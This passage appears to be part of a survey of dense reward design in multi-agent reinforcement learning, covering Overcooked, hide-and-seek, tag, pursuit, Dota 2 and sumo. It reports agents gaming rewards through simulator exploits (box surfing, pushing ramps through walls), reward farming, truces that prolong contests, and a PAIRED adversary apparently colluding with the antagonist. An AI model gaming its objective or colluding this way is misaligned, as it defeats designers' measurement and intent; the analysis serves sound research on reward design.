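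Those habits survived the removal of all bonuses, so they can't be due to agents still pursuing a bonus. Either direction around the ring works if both partners use it, and self-play gives the agents no reason to learn the other. Bonuses could still add to the problem. A cook that was heavily rewarded for onions in training may expect its partner to handle the dishes, while the partner may have learned to expect the same of the cook.

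In *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026) tested agents with partners that shared their sparse reward but had learned from different bonuses. Each set of bonuses had six weights between 0 and 10. Three were for placing an ingredient in a pot, picking up a dish and picking up soup. The other three were for being close to the dish dispenser, a pot or soup.

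The test partners learned with MAPPO from randomly chosen weights. To prepare for them, Powell and colleagues built teams of ten advisers:

1. They chose ten different sets of weights.
2. For each set, they trained a population of agents to behave in varied ways, along with one more agent that learned to cooperate with all of them.
3. They combined the ten cooperative agents by majority vote, so that at each step the cook took the action that most of them chose.

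Powell and colleagues compared four ways to choose the weights. The first chose them at random. The second, a stratified grid, spread the values of each weight evenly over its range. The third trained a small neural network on 41 earlier runs to predict the sparse reward, then used it to pick the most promising of 1,000 random sets. The fourth gave the same 41 runs to a large language model, which proposed ten sets. As a baseline, they trained ten advisers on a single standard set of weights.

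These are the average sparse rewards with unfamiliar partners in three kitchens, from ten runs of 40 test episodes each:

| Method | Random3 | Random0_Medium | Unident_S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One agent, standard weights | 20.6 | 15.0 | 22.5 |
| Ten advisers, standard weights | 67.4 | 36.2 | 35.8 |
| Ten advisers, random weights | 85.6 | 49.3 | 54.2 |
| Ten advisers, language model | 104.1 | 47.1 | 72.5 |
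| Ten advisers, stratified grid | 131.4 | 58.7 | 69.7 |
| Ten advisers, prediction network | 123.2 | 59.3 | 78.5 |

The grid and the prediction network improved on ten advisers with standard weights by 62 to 119 per cent. Voting itself also more than tripled the reward in Random3, even when all ten advisers had learned from the same bonuses.

The grid gives the clearest evidence that variety helps, because its weights were chosen without regard to how well they had performed before. The prediction network was used to find weights that lead to many deliveries, so part of its advantage may come from advisers that are simply better at cooking.

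The experiment doesn't show how much harm comes from partners having different bonuses, because Powell and colleagues don't test the baseline with separately trained partners that learned from its own standard weights. The low baseline scores could also come from arbitrary habits like those Carroll and colleagues saw, or from partners that can't cook. During training in Random3, three of the ten randomly chosen sets of weights led to very poor sparse rewards even when the partners shared the same bonuses. The test partners also had random weights, so some of them would probably have done badly with any partner.

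The three failed runs had the same sparse reward as the others and differed only in their bonuses. A bonus for standing near a pot may have made a cook loiter there, for example, but Powell and colleagues don't describe what the failed agents did. The prediction network's weights partly fit this explanation. Its average weights were above 9 out of 10 for each of the three events, but 1.3 for being close to a pot. However, its average weight for being close to soup was 6.7, so the weights weren't low for every reward for standing in a useful place.

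Researchers also use unusual rewards deliberately, to train partners with unusual habits. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) trains a varied pool of partners by giving them different hidden rewards, then trains a final agent to work with them. A partner might gain or lose 5 points for picking up an onion, or gain 5 for picking up a dish. The weight on completed orders can be zero, in which case the partner has no reason to deliver soup unless doing so helps it earn another reward. The project's website, *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans*, also describes handwritten partners, including one that keeps putting onions or dishes on the counters. A reward designer would want to prevent that behaviour, but here it represents a teammate who is difficult to work with.

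In Powell and colleagues' test, an agent trained with this method scored 26.8, 14.8 and 24.9 in the three kitchens, about the same as one agent with standard weights. Comparing it with the voting teams is unfair, because they had ten advisers and it had one.

*Controllable Complementarity* (2025) makes the habits adjustable instead. During training, its agents receive the bonus weights as part of their input, with separate weights for delivering, putting onions in the pot and plating. In the experiments with people, each weight could be set to "Discourage", "Neutral" or "Encourage", and the agents earned the same reward for every delivery whatever the settings.

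## Hide-and-seek, tag and pursuit: per-step rewards in chase games

In a chase game, designers can reward the goal itself at every timestep, because a player is always either in sight or out of sight, caught or free. This makes the reward dense without making it a proxy for a later result, unlike the bonuses in strategy and cooking games, which reward progress toward a goal. Agents have still found unwanted ways to earn it, mostly by exploiting flaws in the simulator.

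### A point per step for staying out of sight

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world (*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, 2019). They wanted to see whether competition alone would lead agents to use objects as tools. One to three hiders face one to three seekers among walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes. Agents can grab nearby objects, drag them and lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

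An episode lasts 240 steps. For the first 96, the preparation phase, the seekers can't move, and the hiders have time to run away or rearrange the objects. After that, the reward depends on who can see whom:

| Situation at this step | Each hider | Each seeker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preparation phase | 0 | 0 |
| No seeker sees any hider | +1 | −1 |
| A seeker sees at least one hider | −1 | +1 |

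Hiders who stay out of sight for all 144 remaining steps earn 144 points each, and hiders who are always in view lose 144. Nobody earns anything for touching a box or climbing a ramp.

This reward is hard to farm because seekers that let a hider slip away in order to find it again lose a point for every step it stays hidden. They earn 10 points for 10 steps of unbroken sight, but a net of zero for five steps in sight and five out of sight. A reward for each new discovery would be easy to farm, like a reward for each sighting of a StarCraft enemy.

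The reward doesn't depend on how many hiders are visible, although children playing the game would have to find everyone. Once the seekers have one hider in view, finding the other two adds nothing, so they can earn the maximum by following a single hider around.

### Running away behind a box

In the first versions of the game, the arena had no boundary. Dharna and colleagues describe how hiders used their head start to grab a movable wall and back away from the seekers indefinitely, holding the wall between them. They stayed hidden, so they earned a point at every step. The reward correctly measured whether they were hidden, and the physics was sound, since a person with a large board in an endless field could do the same. But the environment had no rule about how far a hider could go. The StarCraft agents that ran off the battlefield exploited a similar gap.

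Accounts differ on how common this was. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win. In Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's list of surprising behaviours, hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only "in rare cases". Both may be right if hiders learned the trick in few training runs but seekers could not stop them once they had.

The designers put walls around the arena and gave agents a reward of −10 for going too far outside it, beyond a square 18 metres across. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's blog post about the project, explains that the penalty keeps agents' behaviour within a reasonable space. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the penalty was a backup in case agents got past the walls.

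If the penalty applies at every step, it is more than large enough to keep hiders inside the square. A hidden hider outside the square receives 1 − 10 = −9 per step, while a hider in full view inside it receives −1. Any per-step penalty above 2 would make coming back the better choice. A single penalty of 10 per episode would be too small, because a hider could earn up to 144 points by staying hidden. Baker and colleagues don't say which version they used, but they describe the penalty as a reward alongside the per-step ones, so it probably applies at every step.

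The walls also helped the agents learn the behavior the researchers hoped for. With walls, training went through six stages of strategy and counter-strategy. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls and put one agent on each team, training reached only two stages, and in most of these settings hiders again ran away using boxes as moving shields. Walls probably make a shelter easier to discover by chance, because a hider next to a wall needs fewer boxes to close itself in.

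### Food and penalties near the edge

In one variant of the game, hiders could also eat. Five food pellets lay near the centre, and each could give the hiders 1 point per step. If this reward had been unconditional, hiders eating all five pellets in plain view would have received 4 points per step (5 for the food minus 1 for being seen), compared with 1 for hiding without food. Baker and colleagues therefore gave the food reward only while every hider was out of sight, and the hiders learned to build their shelter around the food. The condition works like the one on picking up dishes in Overcooked.

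A second variant replaced the reward for hiding with one based on food. Seekers earned 3 points for collecting each of 50 pellets, and hiders lost the same amount. The hiders had 100 steps to prepare while the seekers stood still. They used this time to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in with long boxes. The researchers had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

To keep hiders among the food, Baker and colleagues had also charged them 1 point per step for being too close to the outer wall, but only after the preparation phase. By then the hiders had already pushed the seekers into the corner. The researchers tried two other versions of the penalty:

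| When hiders pay for being near the wall | Experience needed to learn the trap | How the trap worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 35 billion samples | One hider stayed in the corner with the seekers |
| After preparation | 70 billion samples | Hiders pushed the seekers into the corner and then got out |
| Throughout | 140 billion samples | Hiders stayed near the centre and pushed with a long box |

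The penalty slowed learning and changed the details, but the hiders still trapped the seekers every time. To prevent this, the designers would have had to stop hiders from moving the seekers during preparation. Whether they should is debatable, because the hiders' task was to protect the food, and locking up the only agents who could eat it protects it well.

### Surfing on boxes and pushing ramps through walls

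In the main game, hiders began to build shelters after about 25 million episodes by pushing boxes together or against walls and locking them. Some 75 million episodes later, seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After another 10 million, hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage.

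After a total of 380 million episodes, the seekers found a way around it:

1. A seeker drags a box next to one of the locked ramps.
2. It climbs the ramp and steps onto the box.
3. It grabs the box underneath it and uses its ordinary movement action.
4. The box slides across the floor with the seeker on top, and the seeker jumps into the shelter.

A real person can't drag a box while standing on it, because pulling the box forward pushes the person backward. In the simulator, the movement action applies an external force to the agent, whether or not its feet are on the ground. The flaw was in the simulator, and the reward was correct because the seekers could see the hiders.

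None of the accounts mentions a fix. The hiders responded by locking every box they weren't using, after 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. This only partly worked, and their average reward continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Teams of three locked 36 per cent more boxes than a lone hider.

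Restricting the movement action to the floor would have prevented surfing, but also removed the last two of the six stages that the paper presents as its main result. Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of those stages and also list it among unwanted exploits of "small inaccuracies in the design of the environment". Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the team had not expected surfing and found it exciting.

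Hiders also learned to remove a ramp permanently by pushing it into a corner of the arena at the right angle, which sent it through the wall. This worked because of a flaw in how MuJoCo, the physics engine, handles contact between objects. The out-of-bounds penalty didn't prevent it because it applied to agents and not to the things they pushed. Baker and colleagues also built a simpler arena with a single room, where agents lose reward for taking an object outside. That rule would penalize removing a ramp, although they don't connect it to the exploit. In the simpler arena, hiders dragged the ramp into their room before blocking the doors.

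Pushing a ramp through the wall is a better defence than locking it. According to Quanta Magazine, the boxes were too high to climb without a ramp, so seekers needed the locked ramps to surf. If the hiders had removed both ramps, the seekers could not have climbed into the shelter or onto a box.

According to Packt Hub's summary, seekers also launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

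### Why the reward can't separate a shelter from an exploit

| Behaviour | What made it possible | What the designers changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hiders build a shelter | Solid boxes that agents can move and lock | Nothing |
| Seekers climb in with a ramp | Ramps that agents can move | Nothing |
| Hiders run away behind a box | An arena without an edge | Added walls and a penalty |
| Seekers surf on boxes | A movement force that works off the ground | No change reported |
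| Hiders push ramps through the wall | Faulty contact physics | No change reported in the main game |

The reward depends only on lines of sight, so agents receive the same reward however they change them. A hider receives 1 point per step whether it is in a locked shelter or behind a box half a kilometre away. Seekers who use a ramp receive the same reward as seekers who surf if they have the same view of the hiders.

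In StarCraft, researchers can expose shield farming by comparing the return with the win rate. This comparison doesn't work in hide-and-seek, because the reward already measures success at the game. A sparse reward, such as a single point at the end for the team that did better, wouldn't help either, because running away and surfing would still be good ways to earn it.

The average reward over training is just as uninformative. The two teams' rewards are opposite, so when the seekers' average rises, they may have learned a clever tactic, found a bug or met a weaker opponent. Baker and colleagues therefore also tracked how far agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked. A hider can't lock a box while running with it, so if boxes travel far but few end up locked, the hiders may be fleeing with them rather than building. But the researchers caution that the distance an object moves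 doesn't show its direction.

They also tested the agents' skills outside the game, such as placing boxes on marked sites. On the tests that involved handling objects, agents from the first stage, before any tool use, did about as well as agents from later stages. The tests therefore could not show which tactics had taught a general skill.

A shelter would still work after someone corrected the simulator, but surfing would not. Boxes would still block the view, but a seeker standing on one could no longer travel on it. Running away would still work with better physics and would fail only once the arena had an edge. To apply this test, a designer must decide which features of the simulator are mistakes, and nobody had noticed the one that made surfing possible until agents used it.

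### Tag and the price of leaving the screen

The Multi-Agent Particle Environment is a set of small two-dimensional games that OpenAI released for research on teams. In its tag game, three slow chasers pursue one faster prey around two obstacles. *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), which used a version of this game, notes that a lone predator would have extreme difficulty catching the prey.

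PettingZoo's *Simple Tag*, the documentation of a widely used version, gives the reward as +10 to chasers and −10 to the prey for each collision. The code adds an important detail. Every chaser receives the reward for every contact, including contacts by its teammates:

| Contact during one step | Each chaser | Prey |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One chaser touches the prey | +10 | −10 |
| All three touch it | +30 | −30 |

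A chaser that stands in a corner earns as much as the one that makes the catch. The game continues after a catch, and the chasers earn the reward again at each step while one of them overlaps the prey. An episode lasts 25 steps by default, so a team that kept all three chasers overlapping the prey throughout would earn 750 points per chaser.

The code also has an optional distance reward, off by default. When it is on, each chaser loses 0.1 points per step for every unit of distance between a chaser and its nearest prey, summed over all chasers. According to MPE2, the package that now contains these games, players typically start one or two units apart. If all three chasers stay one unit away for a whole episode, each loses 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 points, less than the reward for a single contact. The distance reward can guide untrained chasers towards the prey without drawing them away from catching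 it, and they can't accumulate points from it because it never rises above zero.

Prey have a top speed of 1.3, compared with 1.0 for the chasers, so on an endless plane their safest policy would be to run away in a straight line and never lose a point. According to the documentation, the game penalises prey for leaving the area so that they "don't run to infinity". A comment in PettingZoo's code adds that the chasers should be able to catch them. Neither source mentions an experiment in which prey ran away, so the penalty may have been a precaution.

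The penalty depends on how far the prey is from the centre, measured separately along each of the two axes:

| Distance from the centre | Penalty per step |
| --- | --- |
| 0.9 or less | 0 |
| 1.0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2.7 |
| 2.0 | 7.4 |
| 2.15 or more | 10 |

Prey that keeps running away along one axis therefore eventually loses 10 points per step, as much as it would in constant contact with one chaser, so flight is a bad choice unless the chasers average more than one contact per step. But prey that briefly dodges out to 1.5 units loses only 2.7 points and avoids a contact that would take away 10, so well-trained prey may still cross the line when a chaser is close. The chasers receive no penalty outside and can follow.

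The optional distance reward works against this penalty by giving the prey 0.1 points per step for each unit of distance from each chaser. The reward has no upper limit, while the penalty stops growing at 10 per axis. Once the prey is more than about 33 units ahead of all three chasers, the reward outweighs a 10-point penalty, and the prey again gains by running away. It can't get that far in 25 steps, but turning on the distance reward and making episodes much longer would restore the incentive to run.

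### Pursuit, where predators keep hitting trapped prey

*Adapting the Predator-Prey Game Theoretic Environment to Army Tactical Edge Scenarios* (2018) describes the original pursuit problem as one in which four predators on a grid must surround a single prey that moves at random.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduce *MAgent*, a platform for games with hundreds or even a million agents. Its pursuit game rewards predators for attacking prey and penalises prey that are attacked. They report that predators learned to work with nearby teammates to enclose prey and so "get reward every step afterward", which implies that the prey survives the attacks and can be hit again.

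Suppose a hit is worth 1, an episode has 200 steps and γ = 0.99. One group of predators chases its prey and lands a hit every ten steps. Another spends 50 steps building a trap and then lands a hit at every step. Their discounted returns depend on what happens after the first hit:

| Behaviour | First hit ends the episode | Prey survives and every hit pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chase, with a hit every 10 steps | 0.90 | 8.2 |
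| Trap for 50 steps, then hit every step | 0.60 | 46.6 |

The predators should take the earliest hit they can get if the episode ends with the first hit. If every hit earns a reward, the trap yields almost six times as much as the chase, so the 50 steps without reward are worthwhile.

If the predators could also end the episode by finishing off trapped prey for a bonus, they would gain by hitting it once more first whenever a hit was worth more than a hundredth of the bonus. The same is true of tapping a football before scoring. To encourage a quick capture, a designer would have to make the bonus worth more than 100 hits or stop rewarding hits.

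Zheng and colleagues treat the traps as a success. They present the game as a demonstration of local cooperation, and the predators had to cooperate to close off every escape. The traps also look much like the solution to the original pursuit problem. Since the paper states no goal apart from the reward, hitting trapped prey can be read as the task itself rather than as a departure from some other objective.

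Staying with trapped prey to keep collecting reward can be called an exploit because a pursuit ordinarily ends when the hunters catch something. On a map with many prey, predators lose reward if they leave a trapped one to look for another, so a team could earn a high return while most of the prey are never in danger. Someone who wanted predators to catch as many prey as possible would have good reason to call this a failure.

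The disagreement is about the game's purpose, so more data on the predators' behaviour wouldn't settle it. The published evidence is only a short description and an illustration, with no figures for returns or for how many prey the predators trapped. The practical risk is that researchers will read the return as a number of catches. In the example above, 150 hits on one animal would look like 150 successful hunts, and in tag, a chaser's return of 50 could come from five separate catches or from one that lasted five steps. Researchers can avoid this by counting how many different prey the predators hit, or how often they regain contact after losing it.

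## Dense rewards when both sides are learning

In hide-and-seek, one team gains exactly what the other loses, so the two teams can never both earn more. Many dense rewards lack this property. If each team earns points for its own hits, gold or time spent upright, both may earn more by prolonging a contest than by winning it. A scripted StarCraft enemy attacks regardless of what the agents do, but an opponent that is also learning can learn to prolong the contest too.

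### A fight that neither team wants to finish

In an imaginary contest, two equal teams play for at most 200 steps. The winner gets 10, the loser gets −10, and a draw is worth 0. At each step, the teams can exchange hits that do no lasting damage, and each team earns 1 for the hit it lands. Either team can instead start a serious fight, which each team has a 50% chance of winning no matter who starts it.

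Fighting to win earns each team 0 on average, while exchanging harmless hits until time runs out earns each team 200 points, or about 87 after discounting with γ = 0.99. Even a team that is certain to win should wait, because one more exchange followed by a win is worth 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9, compared with 10 for winning now.

The teams can reach this truce without communicating. In self-play, both sides often run the same policy, so when it becomes less aggressive, both sides do at once, and both returns go up. The truce would be less stable if a surprise attack guaranteed victory. Each team would then gain by attacking just before the other, which could move the first attack towards the start of the episode.

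Now subtract the opponents' reward from each team's own:

| Event | A before | B before | A after | B after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both teams land a harmless hit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| They do this for 200 steps | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A lands a hit | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| A wins | 10 | −10 | 20 | −20 |

The truce no longer earns anything. The game is zero-sum, meaning that the two teams' returns always add up to zero, so no behaviour can raise both. Equal teams still have no reason to fight, since an even fight is also worth 0. But if one team wins with probability w, fighting is worth 20(2w − 1) to that team. This is positive when w exceeds one half, so a team that becomes slightly better at fighting has a reason to attack.

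### What OpenAI Five earned points for

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known use of this correction. Its system, OpenAI Five, beat the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019. In this video game, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the enemy's main building, called the ancient. Each player controls a hero, who becomes stronger by gaining gold and experience. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march towards each base throughout the game, and players gather gold from them.

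A game lasts about 45 minutes, or roughly 20,000 steps for an agent. Copies of a single policy controlled all five heroes on a team. The opponent was the latest version of the same policy in 80 per cent of training games and an older version in the rest.

The researchers wanted to maximise the chance of winning, but they also rewarded things that players generally consider good. They chose the terms at the start of the project, from their own familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes later. These are the main ones:

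| Event | Points | Who receives them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 1,000 gold | 6 | That hero |
| Gaining 1,000 experience points | 2 | That hero |
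| Recovering from almost no health to full health | About 2 | That hero |
| Dying | −1 | That hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | That hero |

A kill brings a lot of gold and experience, which are also rewarded, so the researchers gave the kill itself a negative reward to reduce the total. A hero loses as much reward when it is hurt as it gains when it heals, so repeatedly getting hurt and healing earns nothing, unlike letting shields regrow in StarCraft.

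Gold is easier to farm because a hero keeps the reward for earning gold even after spending it, and new creeps keep arriving. Without a correction, both teams could gather gold on their own side of the map and leave each other alone.

To prevent this, Berner and colleagues subtracted the average reward of the five enemies from each hero's reward. If every hero on both teams gains 100 gold, each earns 0.6 and loses 0.6, for a net reward of zero. If each hero on one team gains 150 and each hero on the other gains 100, the heroes on the first team get +0.3 each and those on the second get −0.3. OpenAI (2018) said the subtraction was meant to stop agents from finding situations in which both sides gain. Berner and colleagues add that only one team can win, so whatever benefits one team must hurt the other. Neither account describes agents that had made a truce, so the subtraction may have been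 a precaution.

It also rewards defence without a separate term for defending, because a team that saves a tower avoids the loss it would have suffered when the attackers collected their points.

### Making late rewards smaller

Heroes become much more powerful during a game, so they collect far more gold and kills near the end. Berner and colleagues explain that the learning procedure would otherwise focus on the late game and ignore the opening. They multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

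0.6^(T / 10 minutes)

where T is the time since the game began. This changes how much gold a hero must gain to match the 5 points for a win:

| Time in the game | Multiplier | Gold worth as much as the win reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 833 |
| 10 minutes | 0.6 | 1,389 |
| 20 minutes | 0.36 | 2,315 |
| 30 minutes | 0.22 | 3,858 |
| 40 minutes | 0.13 | 6,430 |

Delaying victory to gather more gold therefore becomes less attractive as the game goes on, although the researchers don't give this as a reason for the scaling.

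Discounting had the opposite effect, especially early in training. During one training run, OpenAI raised the discount factor from 0.998, which halves the value of a reward every 46 seconds, to 0.9997, which halves it every five minutes. A 5-point win ten minutes away is worth 0.0006 points at the first setting, the same as a tenth of one unit of gold, and about 1.25 points at the second. Before the increase, agents had to learn almost entirely from the smaller rewards unless the game was nearly over.

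### Team spirit

Subtracting the enemy's reward accounts for one team's gains relative to the other's, but doesn't determine how teammates share their reward. A hero rewarded only for its own gold has a reason to take gold that would be more useful to a teammate. If teammates share all their rewards, it is harder to tell which hero's actions earned them, which is the credit assignment problem.

Berner and colleagues controlled this with a number τ (tau) between 0 and 1, which they called team spirit:

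hero's reward = (1 − τ) × own reward + τ × team average

Suppose one hero gains 500 gold, worth 3 points, while its four teammates earn nothing:

| Team spirit | Hero that gained the gold | Each teammate | Team total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.0 |

The team's total stays the same, so the game remains zero-sum between teams. What changes is a hero's willingness to make a sacrifice. If a hero dies, at a cost of 1 point, so that a teammate can gain the 500 gold, the team average is (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4. The sacrifice benefits the dying hero only when

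−(1 − τ) + 0.4τ > 0

which means that τ has to be above about 0.71.

At OpenAI, Berner and colleagues raised team spirit from 0 to 1 over training. They eventually wanted heroes to act for the whole team, but found that a lower value gave clearer feedback while each hero was learning basic skills. They tested this in small training runs, measuring skill with TrueSkill, a rating on which a random player scores 0 and a lead of about 8.3 points means winning 80 per cent of games. Agents learned fastest with team spirit at 0 up to a rating of about 125. By 150 to 175, the best value was 0.5. They expected 1 to be best later in training, which these runs did not cover.

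The timing may also have mattered. When the team retrained the system from scratch, agents got worse after they began using Divine Rapier, an item that drops when its owner dies and that anyone can then pick up. This hadn't happened in the original run, where the item was introduced after team spirit had reached 1. Berner and colleagues suspect that the item changing hands made rewards too variable to predict.

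### Dota with a reward only for winning

The researchers twice tried training without the smaller rewards. In the simpler one-against-one game, OpenAI reports that agents rewarded only for the result trained about ten times more slowly. They reached a rating of 70, roughly semi-professional level, while the best agent trained on the shaped reward reached 90.

The second test used full teams of five. Berner and colleagues lengthened the time over which agents valued future rewards from 180 seconds to an hour, so that the game's result could influence earlier decisions. The agents needed much more experience than those with the shaped reward, but they reached a rating of 155, far above the 100 or so of a handwritten program. They played less effectively at the start of the game and learned to coordinate fights nearer the end, when the only reward came. The two tests have different rating scales,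 so their scores aren't comparable.

This is much better than QMIX's result on StarCraft, where it won no battles when the reward depended only on the outcome. Self-play probably accounts for part of the difference, because an untrained agent loses every time to a competent scripted army but can win against another untrained agent. Dota's creeps also attack the enemy base on their own, so a game can progress while the heroes wander.

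Both tests compare learning speed and strength, and the shaped agents learned faster and were stronger. Neither test shows whether the shaped reward caused exploits. Berner and colleagues call the benefits and drawbacks of sparse rewards an interesting subject for future work.

### Advantages that don't lead to a win

Subtraction removes the gain from activities that benefit both sides equally, but it doesn't stop one side from farming the other. In the imaginary contest, suppose A finds a position from which it can hit B without B hitting back. After subtraction, each hit is worth 1 to A and a win is worth 20. Hitting once more before winning is worth 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8, compared with 20 for winning immediately, so A should still delay the win. B now loses a point per hit and has a reason to look for an escape, but A can continue until B finds one.

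The same could happen in Dota if a team trapped its enemies in their base and gathered gold instead of finishing the game. Berner and colleagues don't report this, but they did find that their shaped reward could fail to reflect an improvement in play. While debugging, a team member set 128 of the policy's learned parameters to zero. The changed version won about 55 per cent of games, yet earned about the same shaped reward. The researchers believe this is why training had not produced the improvement, though they never learned why zero was special for these parameters.

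Agents also learned to send all five heroes down one of the map's three lanes. This brought more reward in the short term but gave up the resources in the other two lanes, so Berner and colleagues describe it as a local optimum. They began assigning heroes to lanes at random during training and deducted 0.15 points for every second a hero spent in the wrong lane. A later comparison suggested that this penalty had helped little.

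Even an error in the reward could go unnoticed because the agents still played well. The agents that first beat amateur teams had trained with a bug that gave them a large penalty for reaching level 25. If this penalty was included when the enemy's rewards were subtracted from a team's own, the team also gained whenever an enemy reached that level. Agents trained better after the bug was fixed.

A zero-sum reward doesn't prevent exploits of the simulator either. The hide-and-seek reward was exactly zero-sum, and seekers still surfed on boxes. Only one side can gain from such a trick when rewards are zero-sum, but that side is still rewarded for using it.

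### Phasing out the reward for standing up

Another approach is to remove the dense reward once agents have learned the basics. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues did this in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), using four one-on-one contests between simulated humanoids or four-legged "ants": sumo wrestling, a penalty shootout, a race to opposite ends of an arena, and a version of the race in which one side only had to block the other.

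The winner usually received 1,000 points and the loser −1,000. In sumo and the race, both sides received −1,000 for a draw. But an untrained humanoid can't stand, let alone push an opponent out of a ring, and self-play doesn't solve the problem of rare rewards when neither beginner can win. Bansal and colleagues found that agents learned nothing from the result alone.

They therefore added what they called an exploration reward. A sumo humanoid received 5 points per step while upright and −5 while down, minus its distance from the centre of the ring and small costs for effort and impacts. This reward then faded out:

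reward at step t = α × exploration reward + (1 − α) × contest result, if the contest ends at that step

The weight α fell linearly from 1 to 0 over the first 500 training iterations, or 1,000 for the shootout, so agents received an exploration reward for only about 10 to 15 per cent of training. Action guidance, by contrast, keeps the shaped reward out of the main agent's objective from the beginning.

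### What happened when the reward stayed

Bansal and colleagues also trained agents that received the full exploration reward throughout training, in addition to the reward for the contest result. In sumo, the agents learned to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. In the shootout, the defender learned to stay upright but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal with its body instead of kicking it.

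The sumo result is close to the imaginary truce. Ignoring the smaller terms, take two humanoids in a match of at most 500 steps, with the researchers' discount factor of 0.995:

| Behaviour | Discounted return |
| --- | --- |
| Stand for 500 steps and draw | 918 − 82 = 837 |
| Fight and win at step 100 | 394 + 606 = 1,000 |
| Fight and lose at step 100 | 394 − 606 = −212 |

(The first figure rounds up from 836.9.) An even fight is worth 394 on average, less than half as much as standing still. An agent should attack only if its chance of winning is above about 87 per cent, and two equal opponents can't both have that chance. The penalty for a draw is too small and too far in the future to change this.

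Subtracting the opponent's reward would cancel the points for standing, since both agents collect them. Fading instead shrinks them gradually. In this example, an even fight becomes better than standing once α drops below about 0.13, near iteration 430 of 500. From then on, the penalty for a draw outweighs the remaining reward for standing.

The kicker's behaviour also follows from its reward, which included these two terms:

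−(distance from kicker to ball) − (distance from ball to goal)

If a kick sends the ball 4 metres straight towards the goal, the ball also ends up 4 metres further from the kicker, and the two changes cancel out in the dense reward. Carrying the ball the same distance gains 4 points per step. The full reward for scoring should still favour a successful kick, but the dense terms don't help the agent learn to make one.

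Agents whose exploration reward had faded out played agents that kept it, with 800 games at each test point, and won by a clear margin. The kicker that carried the ball was easy to stop. The agents that kept the reward also needed more experience to learn.

This is some of the best evidence that a dense reward can hurt competitive agents, because Bansal and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the reduction and also watched how the agents behaved. However, they adapted the exploration reward from earlier work on walking and didn't tune its weights. A better balance between standing and winning might have caused less harm, so the experiment doesn't show that every permanent dense reward would hurt competitive agents.

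*Continuous Adaptation via Meta-Learning in Nonstationary and Competitive Environments* (2017) introduced RoboSumo, a wrestling benchmark in which a win is worth 2,000, a loss −2,000 and a draw −1,000 for each side. Agents also earn shaped rewards for staying near the centre, approaching the opponent and exerting force on its body, and they can keep learning from these shaped rewards during testing. Two wrestlers that push against each other without moving could both collect the reward for force.

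*HARL-A* (2025) separates the stages completely. Its robots first learn to walk, then to push a block out of the ring, and only then face an opponent. In the last stage, the reward depends on who leaves the ring, and a draw earns nothing. Rewarding a robot at every step while it learns to walk doesn't risk a truce, because it has no opponent yet.

### When the level designer takes sides

PAIRED, the training method with a protagonist, an antagonist and an adversary that sets their tasks, has a different problem. Two of its three learners are supposed to be on the same side. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, explain why they didn't simply reward the adversary for lowering the protagonist's score. It could do that with an impossible task, such as a maze with no route to the goal. PAIRED instead rewards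 it for the gap

antagonist's return − protagonist's return

which is meant to estimate regret, the amount by which the protagonist falls short of the best possible result. With made-up scores, the incentives look like this:

| Task | Antagonist | Protagonist | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible for both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy for both | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Hard but possible | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
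| Easy for the antagonist, impossible for the protagonist | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |

The case in the last row can't occur in a maze if the agents are equally skilled, because both get the same maze and the adversary places the walls before either enters. PAIRED worked well in mazes. On an unfamiliar one called Labyrinth, its agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained against an adversary that only minimised their score.

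In the robotics task, the adversary changed the resistance of the robot's joints during the episode, so it could react to the agent it was facing, and it appeared to favour the antagonist. Dharna and colleagues did not fully establish how it told the two agents apart, but they suggest that the antagonist may have helped by learning to return to states the adversary could recognise. In that case both would have been colluding, but the adversary could also have favoured the antagonist without its help if it had merely detected a difference between the agents.

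Dennis and colleagues report success with a similar experiment, in which an adversary applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot at every step. Its agents coped better with changes in mass and friction than agents trained against a purely hostile adversary, whose forces eventually drove those agents' reward to zero. It is unclear how this experiment relates to the failed one, since Dharna and colleagues give no scores or robot model. The published result at least suggests that letting an adversary control forces during an episode doesn't always ruin training.

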